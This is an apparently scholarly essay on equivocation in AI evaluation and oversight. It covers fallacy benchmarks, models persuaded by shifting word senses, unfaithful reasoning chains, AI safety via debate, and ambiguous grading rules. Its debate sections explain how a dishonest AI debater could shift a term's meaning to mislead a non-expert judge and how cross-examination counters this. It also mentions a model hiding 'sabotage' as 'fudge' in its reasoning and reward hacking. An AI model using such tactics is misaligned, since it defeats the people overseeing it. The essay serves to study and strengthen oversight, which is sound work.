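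A difference of several points may not show that one model is better than another. If one model detects 80% of 200 switches and the other 85%, treating the results as independent samples gives a margin of about 7.4 points on the 5-point difference, so the models could easily be equally good. Because both models answered the same items, comparing their results item by item can give a smaller margin. If both were right on 156 items, only the higher-scoring model on 14, and only the other on 4, the margin falls to about 4.1 points. This is less than the 5-point difference, so the result narrowly favours the higher-scoring model.

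These calculations assume that each item provides independent evidence. That is doubtful if a benchmark has 200 items but only 20 words, because a model that misunderstands "consent" may get all ten of its items wrong. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of items by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of items per word and ρ measures how similar the results for the same word are, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for identical. With ten items per word and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 2.8. The 200 items are then worth about 71 independent ones, and the margin grows from 5.5 points to 9.3. Adding new words therefore helps more than adding further items about the same ones.

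### When equivocation is rare

A benchmark may contain equal numbers of switches and controls, but real documents won't. Suppose that 2% of arguments contain an equivocation, and that a detector finds 80% of these but also raises false alarms on 10% of the rest. Among 10,000 arguments, it would find 160 of the 200 equivocations and also flag 980 of the other 9,800 arguments, so only about 14% of its 1,140 alarms would be right. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds, 89% of the same detector's alarms would be right.

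The table shows how the share of correct alarms depends on the false-alarm rate and on how common equivocation is, with the detection rate fixed at 80%.

| False-alarm rate | 2% of arguments equivocate | 10% equivocate | 50% equivocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 47% | 89% |
| 2% | 45% | 82% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 77% | 95% | 99% |

The 2% is an assumption. Equivocation happens to make up 2.00% of LOGIC and 1.94% of a companion set of fallacies from news articles about climate change. But these are shares of fallacies, not of all arguments, and the first mainly reflects what quiz writers chose to include. To estimate the real rate, specialists would have to label a random sample of arguments from the documents they want to check.

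When equivocation is rare, reducing false alarms matters more than increasing detection. In the first example, raising detection from 80% to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are correct only from 14% to 17%. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 2% instead would raise it to 45%.

A low false-alarm rate is also hard to prove. If a detector raises no false alarms on 200 controls, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, if 2% of arguments contain equivocation, only about half of the detector's alarms would be correct. The benchmark should therefore have three controls for every switch, one of each kind described above. With 200 switches, that gives 600 controls, and a detector that raises no false alarms on them would have an upper bound of about 0.5%.

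A high share of false alarms may be acceptable if each one is quick to check. A reviewer who reads 1,140 flagged arguments instead of all 10,000 avoids nearly nine-tenths of the reading and still finds 160 of the 200 equivocations. The same detector would be a poor choice for rejecting documents automatically.

### Contamination, model-written items and disputed answers

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or their answers. LOGIC is at particular risk because quiz websites often publish the answers. Glockner and colleagues warn that training data may also include information about Missci's claims, since fact-checkers tend to choose claims that have spread widely. High scores on either set could partly reflect memorization.

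Matched arguments offer some protection against contamination, because a model that has memorised the argument about patient 14 still has to use the record to determine which version it was given. This protection disappears if the model has also memorised the definitions and the answer for each version. The designers should keep some items private and regularly write new ones about different words. If a model does much better on the published items than on new ones of similar difficulty, contamination is a likely reason.

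Using models to write the items saves time but creates a different bias. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4 to draft their fallacious steps, had graduate students revise them, and then included GPT-4 among the models they tested. A model may be better at spotting the kinds of equivocation it tends to write. It also can't write an equivocation between two senses of a word if it knows only one of them, so the items would leave out the cases that matter most here.

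Designers can avoid some of these problems by starting with equivocations from real memos, reports and contracts, and using models only to write variations. They can also take drafts from several companies' models and exclude the items a model drafted from that model's score. They should not keep only the items that one model fails, because this would make that model look worse than its rivals.

The quality check also has to cover equivocation specifically. Three more experts relabelled 50 randomly chosen steps from Hong and colleagues' set and agreed well with the original labels (κ = 0.856). But only 20 of the 4,640 steps concern equivocation, so the sample had about a one-in-five chance of including at least one.

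Specialists will still disagree about some items, as they did in Missci, where agreement on the type of fallacy was only moderate. Helwe and colleagues accepted any of several labels that annotators could defend. This works well for explanations, such as whether the spike-protein argument is an equivocation or a false equivalence, but less well for verdicts. If both "supported" and "not supported" count as correct, the item can't distinguish a good model from a bad one. Items with disputed verdicts belong in a separate set, where "the sources don't settle this" may be the best answer.

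Errors in the answer key distort the estimated false-alarm rate most. Suppose specialists overlooked a real equivocation in 2% of the controls. A perfect detector would flag all of these, so its false-alarm rate would appear to be 2%. Anyone who applied that rate to documents in which 2% of arguments contain an equivocation would conclude that about half of the detector's alarms were wrong, even though all of them were right. Specialists should therefore review every control that a strong model flags, and a random sample of the rest, before anyone calculates the final rate.

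## Measuring whether equivocation changes a model's conclusions

A model that recognises equivocation when asked about it may still reach a wrong conclusion because of it. The model can accept someone else's equivocal argument, or change a word's meaning during its own reasoning. Researchers have directly measured whether equivocal arguments persuade models, though only with everyday senses of words. There is much less evidence about equivocation in models' own reasoning.

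### Three arguments against a correct answer

*Truth or Sophistry?* introduces LoFa, a benchmark that measures how well models defend a correct answer against ten kinds of fallacy. It has 1,952 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a false claim, and tests models in three stages.

1. The model answers the question. If it gets the answer wrong, the trial ends.
2. A persuader states the false claim without any argument. If the model accepts it, the trial ends.
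3. The persuader gives up to three arguments for the claim, all of the same fallacy type, and the tester repeats the question after each one.

The resistance score is

resistance = questions without a wrong answer after three arguments / questions that passed the first two stages.

A "don't know" answer counts as resistance. The first two stages improve the design by removing questions the model can't answer and claims it would accept without an argument.

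In one trial, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered that Qatar would host the 2022 World Cup. The persuader argued that Brazil was the true host, first because its fans and music created the atmosphere, then because it supplied so many of the players, and finally because a Brazilian network held streaming rights. The model rejected the first argument, offered "spiritual host" as a compromise after the second, and changed its answer to Brazil after the third, writing that "Brazil is, in a sense, hosting the 2022 World Cup."

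The table shows average resistance across the four question sets.

| Model | Equivocation | Average of the other nine fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 20% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 29% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 90% |

(The right-hand column uses the scores for each question set, because most of the averages published for GPT-4 repeat its scores on a single set.)

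Equivocation was by far the most effective fallacy against the Llama models. Appeals to authority and straw man arguments (which attack a distorted version of the opposing view) were more effective than equivocation against GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, where equivocation was only slightly more effective than the average fallacy.

Larger Llama models were more resistant on average across all fallacies, but the researchers' conclusion that resistance consistently improves with model size does not hold for equivocation. On three of the four question sets, the 70-billion-parameter model did worse on equivocation than the smallest model. The scores also depend heavily on the questions. DeepSeek-V3 resisted equivocation 92% to 95% of the time on the three multiple-choice sets but only 65% of the time on yes-or-no questions.

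Telling GPT-4 to think step by step raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points on one question set, with the largest gain for straw man arguments, but lowered its resistance to appeals to authority by about 2 points. The instruction may not have worked as intended, because the prompt that repeated the question also included an instruction not to explain the answer. Any written reasoning probably appeared in the model's replies to the persuader.

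### What else the score measures

A low score doesn't show that the change of meaning persuaded the model, because other parts of the arguments, such as invented evidence, could have persuaded it. DeepSeek-R1 first made up evidence for each claim, and the model that wrote the arguments could use it. For the question about the most abundant element in the Earth's crust, which is oxygen, the invented evidence included a study that put silicon at 55.4% of the crust's mass.

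The equivocation for that question defines "true abundance" as "standing alone, like gold in a vault". Oxygen doesn't meet this definition because nearly all the oxygen in the crust is part of a mineral. Nearly all the silicon is too, but the argument obscures this with the false claim that silicon "anchors itself freely". A model that accepts the conclusion may have missed the new meaning of "abundant", accepted the false claim about silicon, or both.

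The Llama models resisted equivocation much less than other fallacies. False evidence can't easily explain this gap, since the writers had the same invented evidence for all ten fallacies. But they could use it differently each time, and the arguments also differ in tone and content.

Alternatively, the model may notice the new meaning and agree to use it. In the World Cup trial, the persuader stated in the second argument that it was redefining "host", and even called this an equivocation. The Llama model called the persuader "a master of semantic pivots" before giving in. *Truth or Sophistry?* defines equivocation as a change of meaning without warning, which hardly fits this exchange.

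Models often accept new meanings for words. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (Wu, Court and Elsner, 2026) gave nine models new definitions for 150 familiar Mandarin nouns and asked them to translate sentences into English. One definition changed the word for "programmer" to mean "apple". The models used the new meaning in 75% of their translations, and seven of the nine used it in most translations even when the prompt told them to ignore it. In each of the four model families tested at two sizes, the larger model used the new meaning more often. That could help explain why Llama-3.1-70B did worse against equivocation than the 8-billion-parameter model, though translating a sentence is a very different task from defending an answer.

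The score also depends on which model writes the arguments, so it partly measures how persuasive those arguments are. On one question set, GPT-4's resistance to equivocation rose from 65% to 79% when GPT-4 wrote the arguments instead of DeepSeek-R1. All the tested models are several generations old, and "host" and "abundant" have everyday senses here, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would handle two definitions of "consent".

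The researchers also converted the state at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B into words, using a method similar to the logit lens. On two questions where the fallacy led the model to a wrong answer, the words were unrelated to the answer up to about layer 19, included "None" and "neither" from layers 20 to 25, and were dominated by the wrong answer after that. On a third question, which the model answered correctly despite the fallacy, "none" appeared with lower probability, and the right answer emerged at layer 29, compared with layer 23 without the fallacy.

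The researchers interpret the middle stage as a conflict between the model's knowledge and the claims in the argument. A simpler possible explanation is that offering "All options are incorrect" as a multiple-choice answer makes "none" more likely. Three examples are too few to show which explanation is correct. They also don't compare an argument that changes a word's meaning with one that keeps it, so they don't show how the model processes equivocation.

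### The missing control

To isolate the effect of equivocation, a tester needs a second version of each argument that has the same facts, length, tone and conclusion but doesn't change the word's meaning. In the oxygen example, the versions could differ only in the middle sentence. Each would begin by saying that nearly all the crust's oxygen is in minerals and end by concluding that oxygen is not the most abundant element.

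| Version | Middle sentence |
|---|---|
| Unannounced switch | "Only an element that exists on its own is abundant." |
| No switch | "Oxygen in minerals cannot escape into the air." |
| Announced definition | "Let us call an element abundant only if it exists on its own." |

The sentence in the second version is true but irrelevant. If a model changes its conclusion as often with that version as with the first, the switch in meaning has no additional effect. The third version shows how often models simply adopt a proposed definition. All versions should be worded with equal confidence, because Wu and colleagues found that changing "means" to "may mean" reduced the use of new meanings from 75% to 57%. Adding the invented statistic to half the copies of each version would show how much the false evidence contributes.

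After the argument, the tester should ask which element is most abundant in the crust and, in a separate copy of the conversation, which element makes up the largest share of the crust's mass. If the model stops answering "oxygen" only to the first question, it has changed how it uses the word "abundant". If it stops answering "oxygen" to both, the argument has changed what it says about the facts. LoFa repeats only the original question, so its results can't distinguish these two cases.

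Suppose a tester tries 200 questions, and the model gives in to the unannounced switch on 90 and to the version without a switch on 60. It gives in to both on 48, only to the switch on 42, and only to the control on 12. The effect of the switch is (42 − 12)/200 = 15 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about

1.96 × √(42 + 12 − 30²/200) / 200 ≈ 6.9 points.

A test like LoFa would show that the model gave in 45% of the time, but the comparison shows that it would have done so 30% of the time anyway.

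### Recognising a fallacy without being asked

The Llama model's remark about "semantic pivots" shows that a model can notice a trick and still give in. Models also overlook fallacies in conversation that they would identify in a test. *Beyond Detection* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) placed five models in Chinese-language role-plays in which another character argued fallaciously. An interviewer, playing a trusted friend, then asked each model what it would do and why. The models pointed out the fallacy in 34% of the cases that allowed a clear judgement, although their F1 averaged 88.5% when they were asked directly whether a text contained one. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate in the role-plays, at 53%.

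The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The published F1 scores are what one would get if every text in the direct test were fallacious, and a model could then score 100% by always answering yes. In the role-plays, a model counted as unaware if it refused to go along with the argument but never explained the flaw. The six fallacies did not include equivocation, so the study supports testing models in ordinary conversation but does not show how well they would handle changes of meaning.

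### When the model does its own reasoning

No published work seems to measure how often a model reaches a wrong answer because it changed a technical word's sense in its own reasoning. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the field, does not include this problem in its main categories either. *PRMBench* (2025), a test for models that check reasoning step by step, comes closer. One type of error it plants is a statement that holds in another domain but not in the current problem. This could include a technical definition from the wrong field, but it also covers many other errors.

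The closest evidence comes from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025), which tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions in which exactly one answer should be yes, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" One pair compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200. In the published example, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

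The model applied a stricter standard for "south of" in one answer than in the other. Neither answer equivocates by itself, but a report that relied on both would. "South of" is an everyday phrase, and the two standards are not established senses that different communities use.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched its general leaning towards yes or no on similar questions. The rate ranged from 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Models often changed a fact, such as a film's release date, rather than the meaning of a word, so these rates don't measure how often meaning changed.

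The experiment with "mouse" and "letter" showed that a definition can also lose its effect as the text goes on. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* found a similar pattern in a smaller test of 56 word pairs, even when the instruction covered "the rest of this conversation". The model wrote out no reasoning, so the result suggests how a word's sense might change within a chain of reasoning but doesn't show that it does.

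Asking a model to define its terms at the start is a weak safeguard, because a correct definition doesn't guarantee that the later steps use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), seven models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to apply the same concepts when classifying, writing or editing examples. These failures could have many causes besides a change of sense.

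### Right answers and misleading chains

A right answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. The memo about system C, for example, recommended the right system despite using "risk" in two senses. Arcuschin and colleagues found similar cases in difficult mathematics, where models reached correct answers through steps that the same models classified as illogical when asked about them separately.

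A word's usual sense can also influence a model that answers correctly. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, told models that "doctor" meant "forest" and asked for a word related to "doctor". The comparison was between "forest", which the definition supports, and "hospital", which fits the usual sense. In a control prompt, a word with weaker associations, such as "class", took the place of "doctor". The interference score was

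Δ = [log P(forest) − log P(hospital)] with the control word − the same difference with "doctor".

In one model the difference was 16.8 with "class" and 8.0 with "doctor". The model preferred "forest" in both cases, so an accuracy test would miss that the usual sense had clearly weakened the preference. The average score was positive in all 11 models. For definitions that resemble technical ones, such as "thread" meaning "process", the score averaged 2.54, so the odds of the defined answer over the familiar one were about 13 times lower (e^2.54 ≈ 12.7). The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and the experiment did not test whether this interference causes errors in longer reasoning.

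Reading the chain may not reveal which sense the model used, because a sentence such as "patient 14 consented" looks the same in either sense. The chain may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a model that gave its final answer a 97% probability at the first step, then wrote ten more steps of correct arithmetic that barely changed that probability. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), most models wrote very similar reasoning for opposite answers to the same question. If an answer doesn't depend on the written steps, a change of sense in those steps can't have made it wrong.

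Models may even give a word a sense of their own. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) reports that other researchers found OpenAI's o3 consistently wrote "fudge" in its reasoning when it meant "sabotage". A sense inventory compiled from human communities wouldn't list that meaning.

### Agents that share a word but not its meaning

A group of models working together as agents can equivocate even if each one uses a word consistently. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives a hypothetical example. After a power cut, an agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail but can't yet carry a full load. A second agent takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use electricity normally, which causes a surge in demand.

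Nobody has measured how often this difference between technical and usual senses occurs. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) reports that agents on one industrial platform could work from different versions of the same definitions, but it doesn't report how many errors resulted. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measured how far an advertisement drifted from the product report it was based on. Agents interpreted the report, wrote the advertisement and polished the text, and GPT-5 then scored the difference between the advertisement and the report from 1 to 10. The researchers found drift throughout. The score covers any distortion, including the exaggeration expected in advertising, so it can't show whether a particular word changed its sense.

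*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* tests a remedy in which agents apply their terms to the same events, and afterwards reason only with terms on which they rarely disagree. This reduced disagreement by 72% to 96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. The method finds a difference in meaning only if the test events include cases where one sense applies and another doesn't. For example, the grid agents would agree about "stable" if every substation in the test had either failed or fully recovered.

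### An experiment on the model's own reasoning

An experiment could provide the missing evidence by using the blood-sample problem from the last section, in which a research protocol and a hospital record use "consented" in different senses. One group of prompts would keep the word, and the other would replace it with "K" in the protocol and "M" in the record. Every prompt would include the same two definitions and the question of which samples the team may use.

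If the model wrongly includes patient 14 more often when the documents share a word than when they use separate labels, the shared word is causing errors. The labels have to be meaningless because descriptive ones, such as "signed the trial form", would repeat the definition at each use and make the comparison unfair.

The next step is to test whether the written reasoning contributes to those errors. Specialists who don't know the final answer would mark where the sense of "consented" changes in each chain. The tester would then replace the word at that point with the definition from the record, delete everything after it, and let the model continue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses a similar method with arithmetic. It changes the 3 in "buys 3 more apples" to 7 and records whether the model ignores the change, corrects it or carries it through to the answer.

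| Does the shared word increase errors? | Does editing the step correct them? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The change of sense in the chain contributes to the errors |
| Yes | No | The shared word misleads the model in a way that the edited step does not control |
| No | Yes | The model overlooks the definition for some other reason, and the edit reminds it |
| No | No | The errors have another cause |

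Restarting the chain can change an answer by chance, so the tester should also restart it both without an edit and after rewording an unrelated step. The tester should check chains with correct answers too, since a chain can switch senses and still end correctly. The same experiment would work with two agents if one received only the protocol and the other only the hospital record.

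## Equivocation in debates judged by non-experts

The experiment with "consented" works because the tester already knows which samples the team may use, but people who oversee very capable AI systems often won't know the right answer. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers in short statements, while a human who knows less than either of them judges which one gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that lies would be easier to expose than to sustain, because an honest opponent can lead the judge to the small point where a false argument fails. Equivocation may undermine this method because an equivocal argument can look sound at whichever point the opponent chooses.

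In 2019, Barnes and colleagues tested debate with human experts in place of AI systems. The questions were tricky problems from *Thinking Physics*, and one expert honestly defended the right answer while the other defended a worse one. They wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates weren't reliable even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest debater dodged questions and steered attention elsewhere.

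The researchers therefore divided the debates into rounds. Each debater supported a claim with two to four smaller claims totaling at most 250 characters, and the next round dealt with a single objection. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute. These rules made evasion harder, but they also made ambiguity worse, because a claim taken out of its argument loses the context that made its meaning clear.

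### Choosing a definition after the challenge

In one example, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater could reach five by counting three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10", which counts 5 twice.

If "between" includes 5, both counts are right, but adding them gives the wrong total because 5 is counted twice. If "between" excludes 5, the addition is valid, but the second count is wrong because that range contains only 7. The debater waits for the opponent's objection, then says that "between" includes 5 if the opponent disputes the second count, or excludes it if the opponent disputes the addition. This fallacy is deliberate and uses an everyday word, and a single question would expose it.

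The physics debates were harder. One was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the side. Suppose the iceberg contains 1 cubic metre of ice, which weighs as much as 0.9 cubic metres of water, and a 0.2 cubic metre bubble wholly below the waterline. When the air escapes, water fills the hole.

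| Volume below the waterline | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 0.7 m³ | 0.9 m³ |
| Air | 0.2 m³ | 0 |
| Total | 0.9 m³ | 0.9 m³ |

The displacement of the ice alone increases, but the total displacement doesn't, so no water spills. The debater could use "the displacement due to the iceberg" to mean the displacement of the ice alone when defending the claim that displacement increases, and that of the whole object when defending the claim that water spills.

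The word "weight" also caused problems. It could mean the force with which the iceberg presses down or its mass multiplied by gravity, and the two differ slightly because the surrounding air holds the iceberg up a little. Both senses are technical, and Barnes and colleagues expected such problems to get much worse with less familiar concepts.

The judge can't simply rule against anyone who speaks ambiguously, because the honest debater has the same 250-character limit and will be ambiguous too. Pointing out the switch also takes space. Barnes and colleagues' sample explanation of the iceberg trick is about 220 characters long, nearly the whole allowance for objections, and they found that explaining the trick this way didn't work reliably. Punishing ambiguity would also reward dishonest debaters who claim that a question is too poorly specified to answer, as some did in the free-form debates.

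### Questioning an earlier copy

The researchers' remedy was cross-examination, which relies on the fact that one can save and copy an AI system.

1. When a debater makes a claim, the organisers save a copy of that debater.
2. The opponent asks the copy what a word in the claim means. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent will attack.
3. The opponent attacks whichever part fails under the copy's answer.
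4. If the debater later switches to another sense, the opponent shows the judge the copy's answer.

The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers a debater quotes. In the primes example, the copy says that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then challenges the second count, and the judge only has to decide whether that range contains one prime or two. For the iceberg, the question is whether "displacement" covers only the ice or also the air.

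| The copy's answer | The honest debater's response |
|---|---|
| Only the ice | Attack the conclusion, because more ice under water doesn't mean that the total displacement has increased |
| The ice and the air | Attack the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking |
| Neither, or no clear answer | Rephrase the question, then show the judge the evasive reply |

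Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination looked promising. They published worked cases but no figures for how much it improved judges' accuracy, and they suspected that a sufficiently evasive and inconsistent debater could defeat it.

One debate rule could hurt honest debaters by letting the questioner ask a debater's copy the same question about ten times and show the judge only one of the answers. If an honest debater's copy answers carelessly one time in ten, at least one of ten answers will be careless about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Showing the judge all ten would be fairer.

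Nobody can copy a human debater, so the researchers suggested two substitutes. The first was to return to the unclear statement, settle its meaning and replay the debate from there, which requires good faith. In the second, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers the same question. The challenger's teammate then guesses which answer came from the person who had seen less of the debate, and a correct guess wins the debate.

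Commenters on the post found weaknesses in these ideas. A random guess about the answers is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should always issue a challenge. One commenter suggested comparing the teammates' yes-or-no answers directly, but admitted that an obscure enough question could make two honest teammates disagree. Another doubted that copies of the same system would share all their knowledge, since each might concentrate on its own side of the argument.

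Another objection was that some questions, such as whether viruses are alive, have no right answer until someone defines the key term. Cross-examination can hold a debater to one sense of a word, but it doesn't show which sense the person asking meant. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) described a partial solution, in which a "question-definer" explains the wording of the original question without seeing the debate. That would help with "significant" only if the question-definer knew which sense was meant.

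### What the mathematical result assumes

In theory, cross-examination also lets a judge settle a larger class of questions. A judge who works alone can settle questions in NP, whose "yes" answers have short proofs. According to *AI safety via debate*, ideal debaters extend this to PSPACE, which includes every question a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, given unlimited time. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination extends it further, to NEXP, where a proof may be far too long to read.

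In one example, two debaters disagree about the result of a very long computation. The dishonest debater claims a false final result and describes the computer's state halfway through. The full state is too long to write down, so the description is vague and could fit either half of the computation. The honest debater asks a copy of the dishonest debater for one digit of the state, chosen because the two halves require different values for it. The answer shows which half contains the mistake. The debaters then divide that half in the same way, until only one step remains for the judge to check.

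The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, play perfectly and have the same knowledge, and that the judge always judges a single step correctly. "Ambiguity" here means an incomplete description of a computer's state. The result doesn't prove that people can settle the meaning of "weight" by asking enough questions.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano listed cross-examination as their solution to ambiguity, but by then they had found that it didn't solve another problem, obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that both debaters know exists but neither can locate. Suppose a quick test shows that a huge number isn't prime, but nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that the huge number has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it must have none. One of these claims is false,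 but the honest debater can't tell which.

The honest debater can usually see the flaw in an equivocal argument, unlike in an obfuscated one, but may struggle to explain it. Obfuscation also weakens the theoretical case for cross-examination. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust a conclusion only if the debaters could write out the complete argument for it.

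*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed different rules. A prover divides an argument into smaller claims, and an estimator assigns each one a probability. To win points, the prover must identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false, and the prover gains little by challenging any of them. Honest provers can count on winning only if their conclusions don't depend on small changes in the probabilities. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes another protocol.

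However, the rules that reduce obfuscation make equivocation possible again. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might argue that an AI research agent trained through debate is safe. They warn that a debater could define the same term differently in different parts of an argument. They write that cross-examination prevents this but prover-estimator debate does not, and they list the gap as an open problem.

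Buhl and colleagues judge a debate by whether it reaches the same result as an impossibly thorough one, in which debaters explore every argument and counterargument and a human judges the end of every branch. Equivocation could mislead even that process. One judge might approve a count of two primes "between 5 and 10" by including 5, while another approves a sum that uses this count by taking the phrase to exclude 5. If neither sees the other's decision, neither has a reason to object. More skilful debaters wouldn't solve this, because someone has to compare how the word is used across branches.

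Their argument also assumes "good human input", meaning that judges usually reward correct answers. Random mistakes should average out during training, but systematic ones won't. If most judges take a technical term in its usual sense, their error is systematic.

### Recent debate experiments

None of the debate experiments from 2025 and 2026 described here measured how many errors came from ambiguous terms. The closest figures come from a 2023 experiment in which human debaters argued about short stories that the judge couldn't read, and the experimenters recorded why judges made mistakes. Their percentages work out to about 2 of 24 wrong verdicts caused by slight differences in meaning and about 4 caused by the judge misreading the question. The stories used everyday language, and the experimenters didn't record whether anyone had changed a word's sense.

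In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about ten scientific and technological topics. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser who argued for one answer produced no improvement. To limit ambiguity, the experimenters required each debater to stay consistent with a broader position, so that the two couldn't end up saying the same thing in different words. This makes the disagreement clearer, but the experiment can't show how well judges cope without such a rule.

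Two other experiments used tasks with checkable answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% when a critic attacked each solution, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and the judge remained reliable for longer. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words because critics otherwise won almost every debate by writing at length. They acknowledge that the limit reduces nuance and clarity. A critic would need both to explain that a word has changed sense, as the iceberg debaters found.

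*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate helped in three of five pairings of models on code and logic tasks. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A judge can check a claimed bug by working through an example, but needs the field's definition to check a claim that a word "means something else in this field".

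### When the judge belongs to another community

A judge can misunderstand a term even when both debaters are honest. Suppose they are debating whether a hospital should adopt a blood-pressure drug that lowered readings by 0.5 mmHg, and the judge is a doctor. One debater says the reduction was significant. The other agrees, because p = 0.018, and argues only about the cost. Both mean that the reduction was statistically significant, but the doctor may think they mean it was clinically significant, or large enough to matter to patients.

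Barnes and colleagues tell judges to accept any claim on which both debaters agree. In this case, that instruction would turn the doctor's misunderstanding into an accepted fact. Cross-examination wouldn't help, because neither debater has a reason to ask about a word that both understand. Someone familiar with the judge's profession would have to notice the problem, or the organisers could give the judge a sense inventory before the debate.

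A dishonest debater could also choose words to suit the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models tended to defend positions that suited a description of the judge over positions that matched their own prior beliefs. A model that adapts its position to a judge might adapt its vocabulary too, though the experiment didn't test word meanings.

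Adding more judges helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. Carro and colleagues found that weighted voting raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining judges significantly improved accuracy when the judges were models. The researchers didn't choose judges for their understanding of particular terms. A panel of doctors could all misread "significant", but a doctor and a statistician would be more likely to discover that they understood the word differently if they had to explain their verdicts to each other.

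An experiment could measure the effect by having doctors and statisticians judge the same debates. One group of judges would read the original text, a second would read a version with the source's definition in place of "significant", and a third would read the original along with answers from cross-examination. If the definition reduced the doctors' errors much more than the statisticians', confusion over the word's meaning would be the likely cause. Comparing the first and third groups would show how much cross-examination improves accuracy, which the 2019 experiments did not measure.

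## Graders and written rules whose key words are ambiguous

Most oversight of AI involves no debate. A grader, either a person or a model, applies a written rule to an output and returns a score or verdict. Companies use models as graders because nobody could read millions of answers, and the method has spread well beyond AI development. Gur-Arieh and colleagues list content moderation, student assignments, job applications and peer review among its current or proposed uses. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books that the law prohibited because they depicted "sex acts".

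Written rules can also shape the model itself. In constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, developers write a list of principles. The model criticises its own response against a randomly chosen principle and revises it, and the developers train the model on the revisions. A grader then compares pairs of responses and picks the one that fits a principle better, and these choices guide further training. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that the result depends on how the grader reads the principle. A grader applying "minimize harm" might count only physical harm in one comparison and include damage to someone's reputation in the next.

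### One photograph, two verdicts

Suppose a skin clinic uses an AI assistant to manage its files, and a second model grades the assistant's actions. One rule says the assistant may send a software company only photographs taken with the patient's consent. The clinic's data-protection officer wrote the rule, using "consent" as the GDPR defines it. A nurse told a patient that a photograph would help the doctor monitor her rash, and the patient held out her arm. Nobody mentioned the software company, but the assistant sent it the photograph.

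| Sense of "consent" | What the record shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| NHS treatment | She knew how the photograph would help her care, and held out her arm | Complies |
| GDPR | She never agreed to this use of her data | Violates |

"Violates" is the right verdict, because the officer used the word in the GDPR's sense. A grader that used the treatment sense would approve the action, and the officer would believe that patients had agreed to something nobody had asked them about.

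Always using the stricter sense isn't safe. If another rule let the assistant enrol only patients who had consented to a trial, a grader using the GDPR's definition could reject a seriously ill patient whose consent is valid under the Clinical Trials Regulation. A grader could also use a lay sense that matches neither definition. According to *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), laypeople judge consent separately from legal enforceability and rate it lower.

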